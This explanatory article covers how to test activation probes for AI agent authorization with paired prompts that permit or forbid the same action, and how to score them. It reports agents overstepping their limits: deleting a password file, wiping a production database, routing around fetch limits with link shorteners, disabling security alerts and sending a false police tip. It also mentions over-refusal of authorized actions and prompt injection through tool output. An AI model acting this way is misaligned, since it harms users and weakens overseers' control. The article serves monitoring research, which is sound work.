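# Testing whether model probes track authorization with paired prompts that permit or forbid the same action

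## Probes, permission and hard negatives

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity to predict some property of the text the model is processing or of what the model will do next. Researchers would like to use probes to predict authorization, or permission, which is whether the person or policy in charge allows an AI agent (a language model that can use tools, such as a shell or an email account) to take a particular action in a particular context.

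A probe meant to detect authorization can succeed for the wrong reason. Prompts that forbid an action usually differ in subject and tone from prompts that allow one, and the probe may detect those differences instead. Researchers therefore test probes on matched pairs, which are near-duplicate prompts that differ only in the fact that determines whether the agent may act. If a probe responds to permission, its score should change when that fact changes. Most of the direct evidence from such tests dates from 2026 and comes from open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and examine) working on simulated tasks.

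### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which has a few thousand entries in mid-sized open models. Each layer takes in this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call the numbers at any point the model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write that activations hold a lot of information about the model's computations but that people can't read the raw numbers. They trained other models to translate activations into English. A probe takes less compute and is much narrower, since it detects only what its trainer chose.

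Information in these models flows forward through the text, so the activations at the word "delete" cannot reflect a refusal of permission that comes two lines later, while those at the last token of the prompt can reflect everything before it. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, ran four open-weight models, including Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, through simulated office and engineering tasks. To forecast unauthorized actions, they used the residual stream at the last prompt token once the agent had seen the fact that settles permission, and at the last token of the agent's reasoning, just before it wrote the command.

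### From labelled prompts to a score

Training a probe starts with labeled examples, such as two hundred prompts in which the agent is allowed to delete a file and two hundred in which it is not. The researcher runs the model on each prompt and records the residual stream at the chosen layer and token, averaging if there are several tokens, so that each prompt yields one vector.

The simplest way to turn those vectors into a probe is a difference of means. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay reader's catalogue of such methods, uses a toy model with three neurons. Averaging its activations over many texts about cats might give [0.8, 0, 0.35], which defines a direction. A new text's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry in that direction. A text that produces [0.9, 0.1, 0.3] gets 0.825,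 and one that produces [0.1, 0.7, 0] gets 0.08. Because the average over cat texts also contains whatever all English text has in common, in practice one subtracts the average over texts that are not about cats. The resulting direction includes every average difference between the two sets, whether or not it has to do with cats.

Logistic regression finds a direction differently. It picks a weight vector w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·φ + b)), where φ is the prompt's vector, is near 1 for positive examples and near 0 for negative ones. Fayyazi and colleagues used a third method, linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). This gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within both groups. With thousands of dimensions, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate from the data,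 so they shrank their estimate toward a simpler matrix. Their final score averages these readouts over five depths of the network and two splits of the training data.

However it is fitted, the probe computes a single score, f(φ) = w·φ + b, and raises an alarm when that score passes a threshold. Fayyazi and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores for authorized actions in development data, so that one authorized action in ten would trigger an alarm. On fresh tasks, the probe flagged 84–98% of violations (actions the agent took although the task forbade them) and 7–14% of the authorized versions of the same actions. A higher threshold would flag fewer authorized actions but miss more violations. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, compares probes without fixing a threshold. Computing the score took 9 to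 19 microseconds per action on an ordinary processor, and this speed is a good part of the method's appeal.

### Mention, permission and intention

A prompt can mention an action, the person in charge can allow it, and the model can be about to take it. These are separate properties, and a probe trained to detect one can easily end up detecting another.

Suppose a ticket in an agent's context reads "nobody is to touch the staging database". The ticket mentions the database and withholds permission, but the agent might still be about to delete it. In another conversation, a user asks the agent to free some disk space, and the agent is about to delete a database that no one has mentioned. Permission and behaviour can vary independently, which makes four cases, but in ordinary data they usually match. In tests by Fayyazi and colleagues, agents that had read the fact ruling out an action still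 took it in 13% of episodes with Gemma-4 and 2% with Qwen3.8. In the other 98% of those Qwen3.8 episodes, the model did not take the forbidden action, so a probe for permission and a probe for intention would have given the same result. Only the rare violations, and cases where an agent holds back from a permitted action, can distinguish the two probes.

Activations can reflect, at best, the model's own judgment of what is permitted. Fayyazi and colleagues tested their probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The agents mistook instructions signed in the user's name for real requests, and the probe did not fire. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the probe tracks the agent's belief that an action is unauthorized. That interpretation is reasonable, but a probe that had only learned cues specific to its training tasks would not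 have fired either.

### Permission and harm

Deleting a database is very destructive, but it is fine when the owner wants the database gone. Conversely, a harmless action can be unauthorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imagined user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. While making the list, the agent archives several threads and deletes some promotions. Emily loses nothing of value, but she had only asked for suggestions.

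Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks around 44 real cases of this sort and ran four models on them in 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. On controlled pairs of tasks, they did so at similar rates whether the extra action caused direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). This suggests a probe that detects dangerous-looking commands would wrongly stop the owner's deletion and wrongly allow Emily's emails.

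Ordinary software settles permission with access rules, but an agent that can delete files in a workspace may not have its user's permission to do so. Agents get permission mostly through natural language, and often no one states it explicitly. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four commercial and open-source coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, but another was an old file holding the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted it, though a sensible colleague would have asked first. A probe for permission in this folder would need to detect the model's inference about what the user would want, and the model may never have made one. Fayyazi and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the permission or prohibition in the task, as a policy line, an owner's message or the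 status of a ticket.

### Why developers want a probe for permission

Agents overstep outside the laboratory too. Qu and colleagues cite a coding agent that erased the production database of the company PocketOS during a migration in 2026, along with the backup on the same volume. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on live websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one evaluation told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted forms several times, expecting a further confirmation page. The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in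 and sharing personal information, but did not forbid submitting forms. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications.

These cases show why people want a permission probe, but they are weaker evidence that one would work. Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged which click was the last one and had no rule against forms in the police case, so its activations may well have contained nothing resembling "this is forbidden". The OpenAI agent seems to have thought it was obeying. A probe is more useful when a model runs into a limit and works around it, which is how Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report. For instance, several Claude models used free link shorteners to get past length limits that the company puts on some web-fetching tools to block unwanted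 actions.

Developers look for all this in the agent's text, but that text may become less informative. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists unauthorised actions among the things monitoring should detect, and warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a concrete reason. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that use activations do not depend on what the model writes.

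Anthropic already runs some monitors in production that use tools to translate activations into text. As of December 2026, Lindsey's team, which studies the internals of Claude, did not consider them reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defense. That judgment applies to the translation tools. A linear probe has the easier job of answering a single yes-or-no question, but direct tests are needed to show how well it does this.

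### Hard negatives

Suppose an engineer wants a probe that fires when a prompt forbids an action. For positive examples, she collects prompts such as "do not delete the old backups" and "leave the customer table alone". For negatives, she uses convenient prompts, such as requests to summarize a meeting or translate a letter. The probe separates the two sets almost perfectly. But its difference-of-means direction contains everything that distinguishes the sets, and servers, deletion and risk distinguish them at least as well as the prohibition does.

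Now suppose the owner writes "delete the old backups". This prompt is a hard negative because it lacks the property the probe should detect but closely resembles the examples that have it. If the probe scores it the same as "do not delete the old backups", the probe may have learned to detect talk about backups, or situations in which agents tend to get into trouble. Either could be worth knowing, but an alarm built on this probe would go off every time a user asked for a routine cleanup.

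Fayyazi and colleagues included hard negatives in the training data. The positives were turns in which the agent committed a violation. Some negatives were the agent's other actions in the same tasks, which a probe could reject just by recognizing the kind of command. The rest were the same critical action, taken in a twin of the task where the agent had permission. The model is about to act in both versions, and only the permission differs. The researchers write that the twins force the probe to read whether the action is authorized, which slightly overstates what they do. The twins make the type of action useless as a cue, but a probe may still respond to the wording of the sentence that grants or withholds permission.

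Explicit wording strongly affects agents' behaviour. When Qu and colleagues removed only the block of text declaring the scope of the user's consent, the rate at which Anthropic's coding agent overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They concluded that, with the declaration in place, the agent had been matching text instead of working out the boundary for itself. If agents rely this heavily on the declaration, a probe trained only on prompts that contain one may learn to rely on it too.

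The two backup requests cannot rule this out. They differ by the words "do not", so a probe that had learned only negation would tell them apart. The same probe would score "do not keep the old backups" as a prohibition on deleting them, even though it is an order to delete them.

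## How a pair that differs only in permission is built

Distinguishing a probe that tracks permission from one that detects negation takes more than two prompts, and the builder has to control how the extra prompts differ. Researchers in natural language processing developed most of the method several years before anyone applied it to agents.

### Edited sentences

SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. It has accidental patterns that let a model often predict the right label without comparing the two sentences. For example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in contradictions but almost never in examples where the hypothesis follows. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) added revised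 sentences to remove this shortcut. When a premise is revised, the same hypothesis appears with two different premises and has a different label with each. A model that saw only the hypotheses had reached 69% accuracy on the original test. After retraining on the original and revised sentences together, it reached 44%.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took test examples from ten datasets and changed each one as little as they could while changing the right answer. In one example, a caption about two chow dogs standing face to face is true of a pair of photographs, and changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes it false. The rest of the caption stays the same, including any quirks that a model might have been relying on. Models did worse on these contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Gardner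 and colleagues advise a dataset's designers to make the edits themselves, and not to choose edits by checking which ones fool a model, since the set would then fit that model's weaknesses.

Contrast sets can expose a model's failures, but a model that passes may still follow a wrong rule, because nobody can label every possible sentence near the original. The same limit applies to a probe that passes a test on matched pairs.

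For agents, both prompts in a pair give the same task and tools, and the edit changes whether the agent may take a particular action. One label per prompt is no longer enough, because the agent may take the action even when it is forbidden.

### Building one pair

The builder first chooses an action that makes sense both with and without permission. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, used 40 hand-written actions of this kind, such as granting a contractor temporary read access to an analytics dashboard, to test monitors, which are models that approve or refuse another agent's proposed actions. Hu left out actions so harmful that a capable monitor would refuse them even with permission, and actions so harmless that permission would not matter.

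The two prompts have the same task, tools, surrounding text and action details. If one involved a payment of $50 and the other a payment of $5,000, the actions would differ, and a probe could learn to respond to the amount. Qu and colleagues' benchmark uses a cryptographic hash to confirm that everything outside the edited block is byte-for-byte the same.

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the decisive fact, the statement that settles whether the agent may act. The permitting prompt allows the action and the forbidding prompt prohibits it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents acting for an organization, makes permission depend on who is asking, which policy applies and the current state of a backend system. *DelegationBench* (2026) changes one feature at a time. It reports that on an earlier benchmark, AgentBoundary, models blocked unauthorized actions well but often refused authorized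 ones that looked risky. Changing one feature at a time matters because, if a permitting prompt also makes the action look safer, a difference in the model's behavior or the probe's output could come from either change.

Most pairs consist of two runs of the same scenario with opposite permissions. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, also puts two objects of the same class into one episode and gives them opposite permissions. For example, an agent might see two customer files and have permission to share only one. This is a harder test for a probe because the permission and the prohibition are both in the context when the agent acts. A probe that had only learned to detect a prohibition somewhere in the text would flag both files.

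The builder also needs to know where the deciding fact appears, because a probe can respond only to what the model has already read. Fayyazi and colleagues log the first step at which the two versions differ. Before that step, their monitors score between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing, which is good evidence that nothing earlier in the prompts reveals the answer. In *DEPUTYBENCH* the agent has to work out which record matters and fetch it. If the agent takes a forbidden action without opening the record, a builder who labels episodes from the record alone would wrongly count this as a knowing violation.

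Sometimes the fact that decides permission is recorded but never reaches the agent. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, studied five memory systems, which store facts for an agent between sessions. They loaded each system with a revoked policy that permitted a harmful action and a current policy that prohibited it. Two of the five returned the text of both policies without showing the agent which one had been revoked. In four of the nine scenarios, the prompt contained no other rule that settled whether the action was allowed. An administrator looking at the database would label the action forbidden, but the agent's activations could not reflect the revocation because it was missing from the prompt. A builder who included such cases would mistake a storage fault for a probe error.

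Each episode then needs two labels. The permission label follows from the rule that determined which version of the prompt the agent got. Qu and colleagues assigned the behaviour label by applying fixed rules to logs of what the agent did. They needed two logs because coding agents make many of their file edits with built-in tools that never pass through the shell.

The last step is to read a sample by hand. When people re-read 50 of Qu and colleagues' runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario, where an empty file listing triggered a rule.

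### Four cases and three probes

The property the probe should detect determines which of the four combinations of permission and behaviour count as hard negatives. The table uses deletion as the action.

| Case | Probe for "about to delete" | Probe for "deletion is allowed" | Probe for "about to delete without permission" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, agent deletes | positive | positive | hard negative |
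| Permitted, agent holds back | negative | positive | negative |
| Forbidden, agent deletes | positive | hard negative | positive |
| Forbidden, agent holds back | hard negative | hard negative | hard negative |

If a probe should fire when the agent is about to delete something, the most useful negative example is a prompt that forbids the deletion, which the model obeys, because the text discusses deletion but the model doesn't delete anything. Permitted deletions are positive examples, and labeling them as negatives would train the probe to detect something other than an upcoming deletion.

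For a probe that should detect whether deletion is allowed, any prompt that forbids deletion can serve as a negative example, whatever the agent then does. The builder doesn't need to run the agent, so this probe takes the least work of the three to test. A permitted case in which the agent holds back, perhaps because it stops to ask, is a valuable positive example because a probe that had learned the agent's intention would give it a low score.

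Testing a probe for deletion without permission requires two kinds of hard negative. Examples where the model deletes something with permission show whether the probe fires on any deletion, and examples where the model obeys an instruction not to delete show whether it fires on any prohibition. If the test set had only one kind, a probe could get a nearly perfect score by detecting only deletions or only prohibitions.

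Behaviour labels also depend on the model, since the same forbidding prompt gives a hard negative if the model obeys and a positive if it doesn't. At the violation rates that Fayyazi and colleagues measured, collecting a hundred violations takes about 5,000 episodes with Qwen3.8 and about 770 with Gemma-4. This is probably part of the appeal of testing for permission alone.

Another variable is what a model would answer if asked about permission. *DelegationBench* compares each model's judgment with its own action on the same scenarios. A model can judge that it should ask first and then act without asking, in which case a probe for the judgment and a probe for the action should disagree.

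### One pair and its relatives

In an example pair, an agent is asked to free space on a server. Its context includes one message from Nadia, who owns the March backups, and only that message differs between the two prompts.

| Nadia's message | May the agent delete the backups? | Contains "not"? |
|---|---|---|
| "You may delete the March backups." | yes | no |
| "You may not delete the March backups." | no | yes |
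| "Feel free to delete the March backups." | yes | no |
| "Please do not delete the March backups." | no | yes |
| "I would not mind if you deleted the March backups." | yes | yes |
| "Deleting the March backups is off limits." | no | no |
| "The March backups take up 40 gigabytes." | unstated | no |

The first two messages are the basic pair, and the next two are paraphrases of them. A probe for permission should score "You may" and "Feel free to" about the same, but its score should change when the permission does. If rephrasing changes the score as much as changing the permission does, the probe is largely responding to phrasing.

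A negation detector would classify all four of those messages correctly. It would mistake "I would not mind" for a prohibition and "off limits" for permission. Adding these two messages to the basic pair makes a balanced set, in which "not" appears in one permission and one prohibition, so the word's presence or absence predicts authorization no better than chance.

Even when "not" is balanced across the labels, a probe could learn other phrases, such as "off limits" or "feel free". One remedy is to use many wordings, so that no single phrase goes with the label often enough to be useful. Another is to make the permission depend on a comparison. Nadia's message could be "Backups over 90 days old may go" in both prompts of a pair, with the March backups 95 days old in one and 85 in the other. The two prompts then share every word about permission. The larger number would still go with permission,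 so half of the pairs would need the reverse rule, "Backups under 90 days old may go". This version also requires the model to compare the numbers, so if the probe fails, the model may not have made the comparison.

The message about 40 gigabytes doesn't mention permission, so a probe's output on it shows which way the probe leans by default. The builder should decide the right answer beforehand, because models differ greatly in how they treat messages that don't mention permission. Hu showed monitors the same risky actions with no claim about authorization, a claim marked as unverified, a bare claim, and a claim marked as verified. With no claim, approval rates among nine open-weight monitors ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-3B to 92% for Mistral-7B. Adding a claim marked as unverified lowered Qwen2.5-14B's approval rate from 75% to 9% but raised Qwen2.5-3B's from 4% to 99%.

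The neutral prompt also shows which contrast a probe has learned. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, built probes for 17 concepts, including authorization, from about 250 pairs of sentences each. The negative sentences were supposed to lack the concept, but human raters found that for three concepts (moral valence, causation and deception) many expressed its opposite. The negatives for moral valence, for example, were morally bad instead of neutral. A probe trained on those pairs learns a scale from bad to good, and automatic checks cannot reveal the mistake because the probe separates its training examples so well.

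The authorization pairs passed that review, but training on "you may" and "you may not" likewise sets up a scale between opposites. Such a probe could give Nadia's neutral message any score, since nothing in its training determined how to score a message that doesn't mention permission. A builder who wants the probe to treat such messages as lacking permission has to include neutral prompts among the negatives.

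### AuthorizationPairs

The most careful published set of permission contrasts in natural language is AuthorizationPairs, from October 2026. Jing, Chen and colleagues built it in *Same Operation, Different Permission* to test guardrails, programs that review an agent's action before it runs. They did not test probes on it, but the construction carries over to probe tests.

The natural-language part has 50 scenarios. Each scenario fixes a request, including its amount, recipient and purpose, and the policy that governs it. Only the evidence changes across four contexts, two in which the request is permitted and two in which it is forbidden. A variant may change a grant's scope, status or issuer, or add irrelevant material. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of the contexts wrong.

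Keeping the policy fixed improves on Nadia's messages. In one scenario, the request is to refund $75 to a customer's original card for an accepted return, and the evidence is that an employee named Leah has an active delegation of up to $100. In another, the request is to change a patient's care plan at 19:05, after a clinician accepted the handoff at 18:55 and the transfer took effect at 19:00. A reader has to combine the policy with these times and can't just spot a phrase like "you may."

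The two lawful contexts in a scenario often grant permission by different routes, such as an active grant in one and an accepted handoff in the other. This suggests training a probe on one route and testing it on the other. A probe that had learned to recognize active grants would give the handoff a low score, although the action is just as lawful. Jing and colleagues saw something similar with guardrails. After they changed the format in which one model had to give its decisions, it completed 13 lawful requests it had previously blocked and blocked two it had previously completed (Leah's refund and the clinical handoff).

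Three people with security experience independently labeled all 200 contexts. All three agreed on 186, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance in which 1 is perfect, was 0.91. Discussion of the other 14 changed three of the majority's original labels. The researchers then encoded the labels as formal rules, and two separately written programs reproduced 198 of the 200 labels.

The other two cases are borderline. In one, someone has withdrawn an audit approval while a separate marketing approval remains active, and the evidence does not restate who issued the marketing approval. The experts judged the request lawful from context, but a strict reading leaves it undecided. Jing and colleagues kept the experts' labels and reported the results with and without the two cases.

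The agreement figure is probably a little high, because annotators saw the four contexts of a scenario together and could easily spot the differences, while a model is given one context at a time. Still, the contexts are clear enough to judge individually, since two of the eight guardrail configurations, one of them using Qwen3.5-27B, got all 160 test contexts right. Qwen3Guard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, let through all 80 lawful requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, as one would expect if the pairs separate permission from harm.

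Jing and colleagues also had a language model label the contexts as a cross-check. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller relative of the model with the perfect score, finished 196 contexts and disagreed with the experts on 17. In 16 of those, it labeled a lawful request as forbidden. One-sided errors do more damage than random ones, because a probe trained on such labels would learn the labeler's bias toward "forbidden" along with the concept.

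A second part of the benchmark has 1,594 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two access-control systems. Their software computes whether a request is allowed, so the labels are certain and don't depend on human judgment. However, only 23 groups contain the same policy and query in both a lawful and a forbidden state, and those states can differ in several ways at once.

AuthorizationPairs consists of single decisions about a given operation. No agent works toward the operation over several steps, so the set has permission labels but no behaviour labels. It could test a probe for "this is allowed", but not one for "about to do this without permission".

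### How pairs go wrong

The most common fault is a cue that accidentally correlates with the label. "You may not" is a word longer than "you may", so if a set contains only such pairs, the forbidding prompts are always longer and their last token always comes later. Position was also a problem for probes that detect prompt injection, the hidden instructions described earlier. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), the negatives in standard training data differ from the attacks in where they occur in the conversation or in what the agent has just read. For each attack written in a formatted template, the researchers added a clean twin with the same tool output at the same position but no injection. They also added every moment of runs with no attack, so that position alone no longer predicted the label.

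Some cues make a model more cautious in general. Hu's "unverified" tag cut Llama-3.1-8B's approval of risky actions, as it should, but it also cut the model's approval of harmless requests from 70% to 40%. If every forbidding prompt in a set contained such a tag, a probe could score well by detecting caution rather than authorization.

One check on the revised SNLI sentences was to train models to tell them from the originals, which tests whether the editing left detectable traces. Builders of permission pairs can look for leftover cues in a similar way, by training a classifier to tell permitted from forbidden prompts using only length, position and the presence of "not". If it does better than chance, the pairs need more work.

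Reversed labels are a cruder mistake. In the original version of the corpus that Henry used, about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (moving data out without authorization) had their positive and negative labels swapped. If a fraction p of the pairs is swapped at random, the difference between the labeled means, which a difference-of-means probe uses as its direction, is (1 − 2p) times the true difference. At p = 0.72 the factor is −0.44, so the direction is reversed and less than half as long as it should be. Random noise in the activations then has more influence on the direction, and the probe gives its highest scores to the negative sentences.

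Some standard measures cannot reveal that a direction is reversed. Henry compares directions between layers by the absolute value of their cosine, which is the same for a direction and its exact reverse. Reading a few dozen pairs by hand would almost certainly catch an error that affects 72% of them. Henry extracted the concept again from 249 pairs with corrected labels.

A control can also be harder to answer than the risky prompt it is paired with. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text, 124 pairs of a risky prompt and a control with the risk edited out. The model declined both prompts in 43 pairs. In 23 of those, it declined the control because it lacked information, with replies such as "I do not have access to the screenplay". Davide and Collovà treated these 23 pairs as defective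 and set them aside. In 79 of the 124 pairs (63.7%), the model's behaviour did not distinguish the risky prompt from the control. Counting the 23 defective pairs would have raised the share to 82.3%.

An agent might have permission to export a customer list but do nothing because the list isn't in its environment. Its log would look like that of an agent that chose not to take a permitted action. Jing and colleagues guard against this by running every allowed operation in a local environment and checking that it takes effect.

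The hardest fault to avoid is that stating what the agent may do can itself change what it does. In the pairs that Qu and colleagues built, the user wanted the same limits in both prompts, but only one prompt stated them. The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% reported earlier is the increase in out-of-scope actions when the statement was removed, measured on 76 such pairs with GLM-4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. An agent that oversteps only when its limits are unstated will look well behaved on prompts that state them.

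The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. In their main set of 500 scenarios, four other features also varied, including the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files. There, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no statement of scope and in 11.8% with an explicit one. Chance could easily produce that 2.6-point gap. Results on the 76 scenarios also changed with the random seed. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of them under one seed and 6.6% under another.

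If a prompt states explicitly what is permitted or forbidden, its label is certain and the position of that statement is known, but there may be few violations to study. Prompts that leave the boundary unstated are closer to what users actually type, but the builder has to judge what the user would have wanted. A set can include both kinds of prompt for the same boundary, so that the difference between them can also be measured.

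## How a probe is scored on the pairs

The researcher records a probe's score on every prompt and needs to summarize the scores in a way that reveals whether the probe detects only wording or subject. AUROC, the usual summary for classifiers, can be high even for a probe that does.

Suppose a probe should give forbidding prompts higher scores than permitting ones, and it gives three pairs these scores.

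| Pair | Forbidding prompt | Permitting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Export the customer list | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Grant dashboard access | 0.3 | 0.2 |

AUROC compares every forbidding prompt with every permitting prompt, including those from other pairs, which makes nine comparisons here. The forbidding prompt scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.3 against 1.0), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. In general, with φ⁺ a random positive example and φ⁻ a random negative one,

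AUROC = Pr[f(φ⁺) > f(φ⁻)] + ½ Pr[f(φ⁺) = f(φ⁻)],

so a tie counts as half a win.

### One figure for a mixed set of negatives

AUROC depends on which negatives go into the test. If a share s₁ of the negatives is of one type, a share s₂ of another and so on, drawing a random negative amounts to drawing a type and then an example of that type. The overall figure is therefore the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by their shares:

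AUROC = s₁·AUROC₁ + s₂·AUROC₂ + …

A probe for unauthorized deletions can have a high overall AUROC even if it barely separates forbidden deletions from permitted ones. In a hypothetical test set, 90% of the negatives are routine actions such as listing files, and the probe separates these from the violations with an AUROC of 0.99. The other 10% are deletions that the owner allowed, and on these its AUROC is only 0.60. The overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951. If permitted deletions made up half of the negatives, it would be 0.795.

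The mix of routine actions and permitted deletions can also change which of two probes scores higher overall. A second probe that scores 0.93 on the routine actions and 0.85 on the permitted deletions gets 0.922 overall when 90% of the mix is routine actions, below the first probe's 0.951. At 50%, the second probe is ahead, with 0.89 against 0.795. Only the permitted deletions test whether a probe tracks permission, so their AUROC should be reported separately. Fayyazi and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.941 for violations and break it down into 0.985 against the agent's other actions and 0.916 against the same action with permission.

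When only the negatives vary, a probe that has a higher AUROC against every type of negative also has a higher AUROC overall. This need not hold when the positives also come from several groups, because AUROC then compares positives from one group with negatives from another. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty on 11,019 of its outputs. In 66 comparisons, one method had a higher AUROC than the other within each of four tasks but a lower one under some mixture of them.

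### Scores within a template

Dataset builders usually write a template, such as an agent that has to cut a cloud bill, and generate many scenarios from it by changing the names and numbers. Agents break the rules much more often in some templates than in others. Suppose they do so in 90 of 100 episodes of one template and 10 of 100 of another, and a probe scores every episode of the first template 1 and every episode of the second 0. A random violation outscores a random non-violation in 81% of comparisons and ties in 18%, so the AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe's scores don't distinguish violations from non-violations within either template.

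Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same trap in research on mathematical reasoning. Probes reportedly predict whether a model will solve a problem from the first few tokens of its reasoning. Bulut rebuilt one such result and got an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens when comparing attempts across all problems, but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. The probe was mostly telling easy problems from hard ones. The pooled figure splits into two parts,

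AUROC(pooled) = λ·AUROC(within) + (1 − λ)·AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of positive–negative comparisons in which both examples come from the same problem. This share is usually small. With 24 templates of equal size and balance, it is 1/24, so comparisons between different templates make up 96% of the pooled figure.

The remedy is to compute AUROC separately in each template and then average. Fayyazi and colleagues use

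AUROC(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/N)·AUROCₖ,

where nₖ is the number of examples in group k, N is the total, and each combination of model and template is a group. A score that depends only on the template now gets exactly 0.5, since all comparisons within a group are ties. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) avoids pooled AUROC for the same reason but gives every group equal weight. Equal weights make the average noisy if one template has only a handful of violations, while weights by size let one large template dominate. For permission labels the builder can make all templates the same size, and the choice disappears.

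With permission labels, a probe also can't score well just by detecting riskier templates, because each template has as many forbidding as permitting prompts. But pooling prompts across templates can understate how well a probe works. If a probe ranks every forbidding prompt above every permitting one from the same template, but the score ranges of different templates don't overlap, its pooled AUROC over 24 templates is only 0.52.

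### Scores for the pair

Comparing the two members of each pair removes the scenario as well as the template. If P is the number of pairs, the share that the probe ranks correctly is

R = (pairs in which the forbidding prompt scores higher + ½ × ties) / P.

All three pairs in the opening example count as correct here, though the dashboard pair only just does.

An alarm needs a threshold t as well as a ranking. B is the share of pairs that are complete, meaning the forbidding prompt scores above t and the permitting prompt does not. With t = 0.5, only the customer-list pair is complete. The probe flags the permitted deletion of backups and misses the forbidden grant of access, so B is 1/3. A complete pair is always ranked correctly, so B can't exceed R.

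Accuracy is the share of single prompts classified correctly. Unlike B, it gives partial credit when a probe classifies only one prompt in a pair correctly. The table compares four probes with 50% accuracy.

| Probe | Accuracy | Pairs ranked correctly (R) | Complete pairs (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "permitted" | 50% | 50% (all ties) | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each prompt | 50% | 50% | 25% |
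| Detects "not", on pairs that balance it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ranks every pair correctly, but each pair lies wholly above or wholly below the threshold | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The coin flip gets both members of a pair right with probability ½ × ½. On the balanced set of Nadia's messages, the negation detector gets the basic pair right and both members of the other pair wrong. Half of its pairs are therefore complete, twice as many as the coin flip's, although it doesn't track permission. Its R of 50% shows this, and so would a count of pairs with both members wrong, which a probe for permission should almost never produce. The probe in the last row tracks permission but needs a different threshold for each template.

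*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used complete pairs to test whether language models can work out who still has permission after someone withdraws it. In a typical pair, an administrator lets a manager post to a channel, and the manager passes the right on to an agent. The agent also receives a second grant, from either the administrator or the manager. The administrator then revokes the manager's right, which cancels everything the manager passed on. The agent may still post only if its second grant came from the administrator.

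OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judged 32 such pairs. With the full history, it made 62 of 64 decisions correctly and got both prompts right in 30 pairs. Both errors were refusals of permitted requests. With an automatic summary of at most 256 tokens, it made 32 of 64 decisions correctly and got both prompts right in none of the pairs. The summaries had dropped the grant that decided each case, so the two prompts in every pair were identical and no method could have told them apart. The 50% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model could handle half of the cases. Identical prompts also produce identical activations, so a probe would have given both prompts in each pair the same score, and it is worth checking for identical inputs before attributing such ties to the probe.

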